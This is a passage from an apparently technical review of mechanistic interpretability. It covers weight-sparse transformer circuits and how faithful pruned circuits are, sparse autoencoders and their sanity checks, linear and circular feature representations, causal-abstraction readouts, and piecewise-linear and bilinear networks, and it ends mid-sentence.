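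The argument for modules is that they reduce the amount an observer has to examine, especially if a behaviour depends on only one module and the observer can ignore the rest. The GPT-2 result gives this argument some support, since few examples in the modular version needed all four clusters. But the observer has to use the module boundaries to get this benefit. Nainani's program tested every unit in turn, whichever module it belonged to, which may be one reason it was only about 2 per cent faster on the modular network. A program that first turned off whole modules to find the ones that mattered, and then searched only those, could save much more time.

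## Sparse connections

In Nainani's experiment, most of the improvement came from a penalty that removes connections without grouping the remaining ones into modules. Sparse connections may therefore make a network easier to interpret even when it has no modules.

Weight sparsity, another name for sparse connections, means that a network has few connections between its units. Activation sparsity, which improved the unit scores in Dreyer and colleagues' training experiments, means that few units are active at once. A network can have either without the other. For example, most units can be inactive at any moment even if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

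Weight sparsity doesn't imply modularity either. Ten units with 15 of the 45 possible connections can form two groups of five, with seven connections inside each group and one between them, so only a fifteenth of each group's connection strength leads out of it. But 15 connections can also form the Petersen graph, in which every unit has three neighbours. The best division of that network into two groups of five cuts five connections, and a third of each group's connection strength leads out. Without modules, sparsity mostly simplifies an observer's work locally. If each unit has ten incoming connections, tracing one unit back through three layers can still lead to 1,000 others.

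### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in this list is called a channel. In an ordinary model, each unit reads from and writes to nearly all the channels, but in a weight-sparse model it can use only a few. This discourages the model from spreading a feature over many channels.

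After each training step, a program kept the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share it kept fell steadily from 100 per cent, usually over the first half of training. The next step could still change a weight that was at zero, so a removed connection could return if its weight grew large enough to displace another. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

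Gao and colleagues also made the activations somewhat sparse by allowing only a quarter of them at each point to differ from zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but too much worsened it. They left one part of the model dense, a table of how often each token follows each other token. The table improves the predictions, is easy to understand, and means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

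### Isolating a circuit for each task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it. It trains on-off switches, as Csordás and colleagues did, but for units instead of weights, and adjusts them to reduce

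task loss + c × (number of units kept)

where c determines how strongly it favours small circuits. A unit that is off has a constant activation, equal to its average over the training data. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Gao and colleagues usually required a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

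A sparse model and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code were both pruned to the same loss on the tasks. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Removing a circuit from the full model severely impaired performance on the task, so the units in the circuit were necessary as well as sufficient.

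As with Golechha and colleagues' modular networks, part of the difference arises because a network with fewer connections has fewer to include in a circuit, even if the circuit contains just as many units. The sparse circuit is easier to draw and check, but having a sixteenth as many connections does not mean that it uses a sixteenth as many units.

### The string-closing circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections, where reading from a channel and writing to one each count as a unit. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, and the circuit handles it as follows:

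- Connections from the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, lead to two neurons in the first MLP block. One neuron, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- The MLP block writes both results to the residual stream, where a later attention head reads them. The detector's signal becomes the head's key, which determines how much attention a token can attract.
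- The classifier's signal becomes the head's value, which is the information that the head copies from the tokens it attends to.
- At the end of the string, the head multiplies each earlier token's key by a query. The query is always positive, so the opening mark attracts most of the attention.
- The head copies the value from the opening mark, and its output connection makes the matching closing mark more likely.

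An example with invented numbers illustrates the last two steps. The attention a token receives is proportional to e raised to the power of its query-key product. If this product is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 19 other tokens, the mark receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 96 per cent, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is about +0.96 or −0.96, and the sign determines which mark the model uses to close the string.

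Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value for all the training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query, so treating the query as constant is a good but imperfect approximation. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. Because there are so few other connections, the researchers are optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

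A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, and another applies a threshold to turn the average into a yes-or-no answer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They also fooled it by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

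Predictions like these are better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because the researchers made them from the explanation and tested them on the unpruned model. But they examined only three tasks in this detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each circuit took about a day of work. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. For more complex tasks, features are often still spread over several units that also have other functions.

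### Capability, size and cost

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Making the layers wider improves this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero ones the same, the models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. A wider model has more places to put each connection, and fewer connections per unit. Longer training also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

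Gao and colleagues could not keep their weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Much of the extra computation is needed because scattered nonzero weights don't form the dense blocks of numbers that chips like Nvidia's H100 multiply fastest. The H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Barez and colleagues also list scalability, along with unstable training, as the method's main limitations.

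Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every MLP block. The training objective is to translate accurately and to preserve the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the activation it would have had for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same features, but changing one channel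 at a time can't show that it processes them with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

### Whether pruned circuits are faithful

A replication in February 2026 supported the main result but cast doubt on the circuits. The researcher trained sparse models on simple English stories and measured circuit size by counting units instead of connections. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, so the effect does not depend entirely on counting connections. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was not as large.

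The researcher then examined whether the circuits did the same thing inside the full model. Four results suggested that they often did not:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
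- In the full model, one attention head looked mainly at the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. It still worked because the remaining value units responded almost only to names.
- Some units changed their role. One identified questions in the pruned circuit, but its activation in the full model did not distinguish questions from statements.
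- Some circuits failed on new sentences that the full model could handle. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. Pruning used only pairs of names of opposite gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. On pairs of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it almost none.

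The nonsense task shows that searching for a small circuit can create a behaviour instead of finding one, as Béna and Goodman had warned about weight masks. Normalisation, which rescales activations before the model's output, may be one cause. Pruning shrinks the activations, so the final normalisation enlarges whatever remains, and a few weak signals can then determine the answer. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made circuits much larger. It improved performance on same-gender pairs in a large model but worsened it in a smaller one, so normalisation is not the whole explanation.

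The replication set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 units for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. It is therefore unclear how often the original circuits have the same faults, though the successful predictions about bracket counting are good evidence for that circuit.

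Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. In early experiments, they found it much harder to pass a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values that the unit takes on other inputs. In a reply to the replication, another researcher reported similar problems with a different kind of pruning. When a program can remove many units at once, it can end up removing ones whose effects cancel out. The researcher suggested removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant units, so that the result can't depend on a convenient combination. As the researcher who did the replication also stressed, none of this shows that weight-sparse training itself fails. But the figure of 16 will remain uncertain until someone repeats the comparison at equal loss with a more faithful pruning method.

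### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided choosing tasks by asking whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text. They set the weight to zero and found the tokens at which the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

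To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied. Suppose the loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, this recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.3408, this recovers 20 per cent. The score is 0.80, the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.20. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens.

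The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The robust rate is stricter because it requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text. The story models are from the February 2026 replication, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model.

| Model | One new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
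| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives ranges of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the less strict rates.

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. About 98 per cent of the sparse model's weights are zero. If each model has a million weights, including zeros, and the robust rates hold throughout, the sparse model would have 20,000 nonzero weights, about 1,900 of them with a rule. The dense model would have about 15,000 weights with a rule and 985,000 without one. For someone trying to explain the whole model, most of the sparse model's advantage therefore comes from having far fewer weights to explain.

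The comparison matches the models by architecture rather than performance, and single weights in a dense model usually have smaller effects, which are harder to measure. The choice of text sample accounted for about half of the variation in Pythia's scores, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in the sparse models. Changing the language model that wrote the rules also shifted the rates by as much as 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

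A successful rule identifies when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight contributes. Most rules only check for particular tokens, but they can be more informative than a description of the unit. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model appears simply to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

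### Cheaper ways to make a network sparse

Training a sparse model from scratch takes too much compute for most purposes, so researchers have also added sparsity to existing models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) left the weights dense and reduced the number of links between tokens. Its version of attention can switch a link off completely, and further training removes as many links as it can while keeping the loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its links, with a target loss of 3.50 and an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights, kept 0.44 per cent, with a target loss of 2.29 and an original loss of 2.25.

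The resulting circuits had 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections, but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads. This again suggests that the gain looks larger when measured in connections than in parts. The reduction in parts was still considerable on some tasks. For example, the researchers needed 61 heads to explain how the original GPT-2 copies a letter from an earlier sequence, and 9 in the sparse model.

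*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates each weight matrix W of a trained model by a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. This inserts a row of new units, each with relatively few connections, between the inputs and the outputs. After the researchers trained the remaining weights further, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.44. A model they trained sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. Both models were only about 68 per cent sparse, so this does not show that the method can match Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

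Yan and colleagues also tested whether sparsity was responsible for the small circuits. They used two methods to split one matrix exactly into two dense ones, and both dense versions needed more connections than the sparse version to have the same effect on each task. Inserting new units is therefore not enough to produce small circuits. But counting connections again favours the sparse version, because each unit in a dense version connects to nearly every input and output.

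A test with people avoids this problem. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced only the last layer of a trained network, which adds up features to score each possible answer. They fitted the new layer with a penalty on its weights, which takes hours on a single graphics processor. With 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent.

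Crowd workers saw pictures of five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. They then chose which of three photographs they thought the network would rate highest for that class. They were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the dense one, while guessing would give 33 per cent. Both layers received the same features, so the difference came from the last layer's weights. This is the most direct evidence that sparse connections help people predict a network, although it tests only one layer and one kind of prediction.

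The method also exposed a fault in a language model that rates comments as toxic. Earlier researchers had retrained the model to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse last layer and found that the model now treated such words as evidence against toxicity. They confirmed this by adding "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment, which lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the threshold. The sparse layer showed which features the model used, but not how the dense layers below had computed them.

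## Features as directions: linear representation

Ordinary models, unlike weight-sparse ones, can spread a feature over many units. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such a feature is still easy to read because it corresponds to a direction in activation space.

### Reading, changing and combining features

Write the activations of all the units at one point in a model as a list of numbers, h. The hypothesis is that

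h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₘφₘ

where φᵢ is the direction of feature i, a fixed vector of length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's strength on the current input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every concept a model represents, from a weak version, which covers only some. In both versions, a feature can be a complicated function of the input, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stress that only the step from the features' strengths to the activations has to be linear.

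Suppose two units represent feature A in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and feature B in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to it. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 3). An observer who knows the directions can do three things:

- Read a feature with a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For A this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, and for B it gives −0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.
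- Change a feature by adding a vector. Adding twice B's direction gives (−0.6, 4.2), which raises B from 1 to 3 and leaves A at 3.
- Combine features by addition. Ten directions are enough to work out the activations for every combination of ten features.

Both units respond to both features, so neither unit has a simple description, although the system as a whole does.

Elhage and colleagues give reasons to expect this arrangement. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature with a single weighted sum. A nonlinear representation would take more steps to use. Experiments also support the weak version. Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted to predict a concept from activations, and of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction. One such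 direction makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. They caution that this doesn't show it is the model's only representation of refusal.

### Three features in two dimensions

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. A network can represent a third feature by placing the three directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two, an effect called interference. A ReLU removes some of this interference by setting negative readings to zero. The table shows the readings for features A, B and C when each active feature has a strength of 1.

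| Active features | Dot products for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A lone feature reads perfectly, but two active features each read half their true strength, and three cancel out.

Whether the third feature is worth this trouble depends on how often features are active. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the others, and the network's loss is the sum of the squared errors. One option is to give A and B directions at right angles and drop C, always guessing its average value, p. The expected loss is then

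p(1 − p)

With three directions, errors occur only when at least two features are active. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), which costs 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. All three are active with probability p³, which costs 3. The expected loss is

0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

Sharing the space and dropping C give the same loss when p is one third. If features are active half the time, sharing gives a loss of 0.56 and dropping C gives a loss of 0.25. If they are active 1 per cent of the time, sharing gives a loss of about 0.00015 and dropping C gives a loss of 0.0099, about 65 times as much. For rare features, the loss from dropping one is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from interference is roughly proportional to p², because features interfere only when they are active together.

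This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, even a lone feature would produce two errors of 0.5, and Elhage and colleagues show that a linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. They also trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and reconstruct it with a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

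Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units don't prove superposition, since they can also occur in networks with enough units for every feature, as in the two-unit example above.

If superposition occurs, activations are harder to interpret even when all the directions are known. In the triangle, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same activations as strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three features cancel. If features are rare, the explanation with only two active features is more plausible.

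### Recovering the directions

Sparse autoencoders rely on the same preference for few active features, but they have to find the directions as well. From the activations h, an encoder calculates a strength for each direction in a dictionary, which is usually much larger than the number of units:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations as the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the vectors dⱼ are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise

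(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, but it also makes the remaining ones too small. A variant called Top-k therefore drops this term and keeps only the k largest strengths. People or language models then try to name each direction by looking at the text on which it is most active.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers have extracted millions of features in this way, that many have a clearer meaning than single units, and that changing some of them alters a model's behaviour. But they also describe several faults:

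- In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed its direction. Anyone who relies on the general feature's label will be wrong about that word.
- In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. This can usefully separate river banks from investment banks, but it can also produce features for single words with little meaning.
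- Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, although common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable.

If the method found the model's own features, its results should hardly depend on the random starting point. Their instability suggests that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

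In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true directions were known. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 features active at a time, some far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all for the most common features, and Top-k recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, Top-k recovered 99.9 per cent, while another type found 3 of the 3,200. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the directions, but most of the methods missed them and still rebuilt the activations fairly well.

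Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with restricted ones on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one restricted version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version scored 0.87 on how well short descriptions predicted its features' activity, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. On a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the fully trained version scored 0.72.

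These directions were not really random, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In another type of autoencoder, fixing them reduced the share of variation explained from 85 to 58 per cent. Learning the directions therefore helps, but completely fixed directions matched learned ones in one comparison of how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as a text's language or topic. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method as a whole.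 The high scores for autoencoders on randomised language models, described above, support the same criticism.

Another approach is to change the model so that its features are easier to recover. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work that continues training a language model jointly with its autoencoder, while keeping the dictionary's directions nearly at right angles to one another. This limits interference between features and makes it more likely that only one combination of features fits the activations.

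### Circles and magnitudes

Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order, and the months as points on another. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

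An observer can still read the day with two dot products, one for each axis of the circle's plane, but adding a vector no longer works as it does for a single direction. On a perfect circle, the days are about 51 degrees apart. Starting at Tuesday and adding the step from Monday to Tuesday gives a point well outside the circle, between the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday. Repeating the step never brings the result closer to Thursday's direction than to Wednesday's. To move forward by one day, the observer has to rotate the point.

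The circle also suggests that points between two days mean something, such as a time of day. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* concludes that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little evidence for this in experiments mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

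They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Stating a time of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for events such as a train's departure. Moving them in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activations mostly moved along the line from the centre to one of the days, so the uncertainty affected their strength more than their direction.

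A better description may therefore be seven directions that happen to lie in a circle, each with its own strength. This is close to the ordinary linear hypothesis. The evidence for separate states is weaker near the output, where the same movement produced smoother changes. Part of the stepwise pattern also comes from the weekday words among the model's possible outputs, since the pattern weakened but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words.

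Codes that depend on magnitude depart further from the hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. When trained to repeat sequences of symbols, these networks learned nonlinear codes. Researchers call the codes onion representations because the items of a sequence lie in layers of different magnitude.

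A simplified version shows why a dot product fails. Suppose each of two symbols is either +1 or −1, and a single unit stores the first symbol plus a tenth of the second. The four possible activations are:

| First symbol | Second symbol | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

The sign of the activation gives the first symbol, but no single threshold gives the second, because its value alternates down the list. To find the second symbol, an observer has to identify the first, subtract its contribution from the activation and look at the sign of the remainder. This takes more steps, but the rule is still short, so a nonlinear code is not necessarily hard to describe.

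As of 2025, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had found a nonlinear representation of this kind that a pretrained large language model demonstrably uses. A representation that seems nonlinear can also turn out to be linear when researchers choose different features. For example, researchers first reported a nonlinear representation of the board in a network trained on the game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

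### What a flexible readout can find

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that letting the observer use nonlinear readouts without further limits makes a common test of explanations meaningless. Such readouts seem a natural choice if some codes are nonlinear.

The test comes from an approach called causal abstraction and checks whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. In one task, a text mentions Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names reappear in their original order. The researchers run the network on two texts and use a reversible map to translate the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They then copy those coordinates from one run into the other, translate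 back and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. They train the map to make this happen as often as possible.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few further conditions, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that performs the task. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for any required answer, each layer has some set of activations that produces it. The first condition means that the activations identify the input completely, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign the correct value of the variable to every input. After a swap, the map can also supply activations that lead to the required answer. The map can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

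The researchers also found such maps in practice. With a flexible nonlinear map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights. In the model with 410 million parameters, the match stayed nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and the quality of its match roughly followed the model's accuracy.

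The linear test is therefore more informative because it can fail. But linearity is then partly a condition the observer imposes, and an observer who allows only linear maps will never find an onion code. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies a more complicated map. One approach is to include the map in the explanation's length, as with the rotations of activation space discussed earlier, because a flexible map may have far more parameters than the algorithm it is supposed to reveal. Researchers who fitted nonlinear probes faced the same problem and tried measuring description length, but never agreed on a solution.

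Another check is to test the map on new inputs, because the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it will work outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on others, it mostly failed. This suggests that it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable. Maps did work on new texts with familiar names, so a test set exposes the problem only if it changes what the map may have memorized, in this case the names.

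### Mixed selectivity in brains

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables. The term is broader than polysemanticity because the variables may be related and the response may depend on their combination. For example, a neuron might fire at a rate of 5 + 3v + 2s, where v is the value of a reward and s is the salience of a signal (how much it stands out). Another neuron might fire only when a light and a sound occur together.

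The first kind of mixing fits the linear hypothesis directly, since each variable adds a fixed pattern to the population's activity. The second kind makes a single neuron harder to describe but can make more features readable with a weighted sum. Let x be 1 when there is a light and y be 1 when there is a sound. No weighted sum of x and y can identify the cases in which exactly one is present. If a third neuron signals the product xy, the sum x + y − 2xy is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise.

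Neurons can mix features even when there are no more features than neurons, so mixed selectivity alone is not evidence of superposition. Klindt and colleagues found that some directions in visual cortex are easier to interpret than single neurons, which could happen with or without superposition. To establish superposition, researchers would have to compare the number of features with the number of neurons that represent them, but their recordings usually include only a small fraction of those neurons.

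Even a single neuron's activity can sometimes be separated into parts if the parts have different shapes over time. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes DUNL, a method that Ba and his colleagues developed to do this. DUNL models a neuron's average activity as a sum of short response shapes, each starting at the time of an event and scaled by a strength. As in other sparse autoencoders, only a few strengths differ from zero. The method also accounts for the randomness of spike counts and works on single trials instead of averages over many.

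Suppose salience produces 4 spikes in the first half of a response and 1 in the second, while value produces 1 and 3. A response of 9 and 5 spikes then corresponds to a salience of 2 and a value of 1. The total of 14 spikes would not be enough to separate salience from value. Ba reports that DUNL separated the responses of dopamine neurons into salience and value in this general way, and detected events in thalamus recordings made while researchers stimulated an animal's whiskers.

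People still have to decide what each recovered component means. Ba himself asks whether the components are the true ones, the same question that Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data raised about language models. When researchers control the events in an experiment, they can at least check whether a component's timing and strength follow what they presented to the animal. This is harder when animals behave freely, because researchers may not know which events affected the neuron.

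## Approximately linear computation

If a network's computation is approximately linear, the combined effect of several inputs is close to the sum of their separate effects, so an observer can mostly ignore interactions between them. Representing features as directions does not guarantee this, because the network can still combine those features in complicated ways.

### Counting interactions

For two inputs that are each off (0) or on (1), an observer can always describe the output as

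y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₁₂x₁x₂

Here c is the output when both inputs are off, a₁ and a₂ are the effects of turning on each input alone, and a₁₂ is their interaction. If the output is 2 with neither input on, 5 with only the first, 6 with only the second and 12 with both, the separate effects are 3 and 4. Adding them to the 2 gives 9, which is 3 less than the actual output of 12, so the interaction is 3.

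With ten inputs, the formula has one constant, 10 single effects, 45 pairwise interactions and 968 interactions among three or more inputs. If only the single effects matter, 11 exact measurements are enough to find all the coefficients. If pairs matter too, the observer needs 56 measurements. If interactions of every size matter, the observer has to measure all 1,024 combinations of inputs.

A system is globally linear if a given change in the input has the same effect everywhere, and locally linear if this holds only near a particular input. The curve y = x² is locally linear. Near x = 3, raising x by 0.01 raises y by about 0.06, but near x = −3 the same change lowers y by about 0.06. Averages over many units or moments can also follow a linear rule even when each unit is strongly nonlinear, so an observer can predict the averages without knowing what any one unit does.

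### Networks made of linear pieces

As long as no unit in a ReLU network switches between off (an output of zero) and on, the network computes only weighted sums, so it is exactly linear. Take a network with two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (3, 1), both units are on and the formula reduces to 2x₂, so small changes in x₁ have no effect. At (1, 3), the second unit is off and the formula becomes x₁ + x₂. The other two on-off patterns each give a different formula.

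*Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) describes a way to split a ReLU network into all its linear pieces, one for each on-off pattern of its units that occurs. A bank could then see exactly how each detail of a loan application affected the predicted risk of default. The paper's example network for mortgages has two hidden layers of five units, which allow at most 1,024 patterns. A network with 100 units allows up to about 10³⁰, although far fewer may occur in practice. Each piece is simple to describe, but nobody could read that many, and a moderately large change to an input can move it into a different piece.

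Sudjianto and Zhang give sparse ReLU networks four stars out of four for local linearity and one for global linearity. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Penalising the weights can reduce the number of linear pieces in the network. In a small example where the network had to learn a circular boundary, the penalty left a little over ten pieces that mattered.

Removing the nonlinear function altogether gives a deep linear network:

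f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x

The weight matrices of a deep linear network multiply into a single matrix, so three layers of 100 units, with 30,000 weights in total, can compute only what one layer with 10,000 weights can. Learning is still nonlinear, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others. Theorists therefore use these networks to study training in a case they can solve. *Feature Resemblance* (2026), for example, uses one as a simplified model of a deep network and trains it one layer at a time on orthogonal inputs. With the other layers fixed, the output is linear in the weights being trained, which makes the mathematics easier but the training less realistic.

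A model can also be linear in form without being easy to explain. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that every layer of a linear transformer produces a linear function of its input, so it can't represent a quadratic function. But the coefficients of the linear function depend on the input in nonlinear and sometimes complex ways, which an observer would also have to explain.

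### Bilinear layers

Bilinear layers are a compromise that allows interactions between pairs of inputs but no others. In place of the usual nonlinear function, the layer computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. For a unit with weights w and v, this gives

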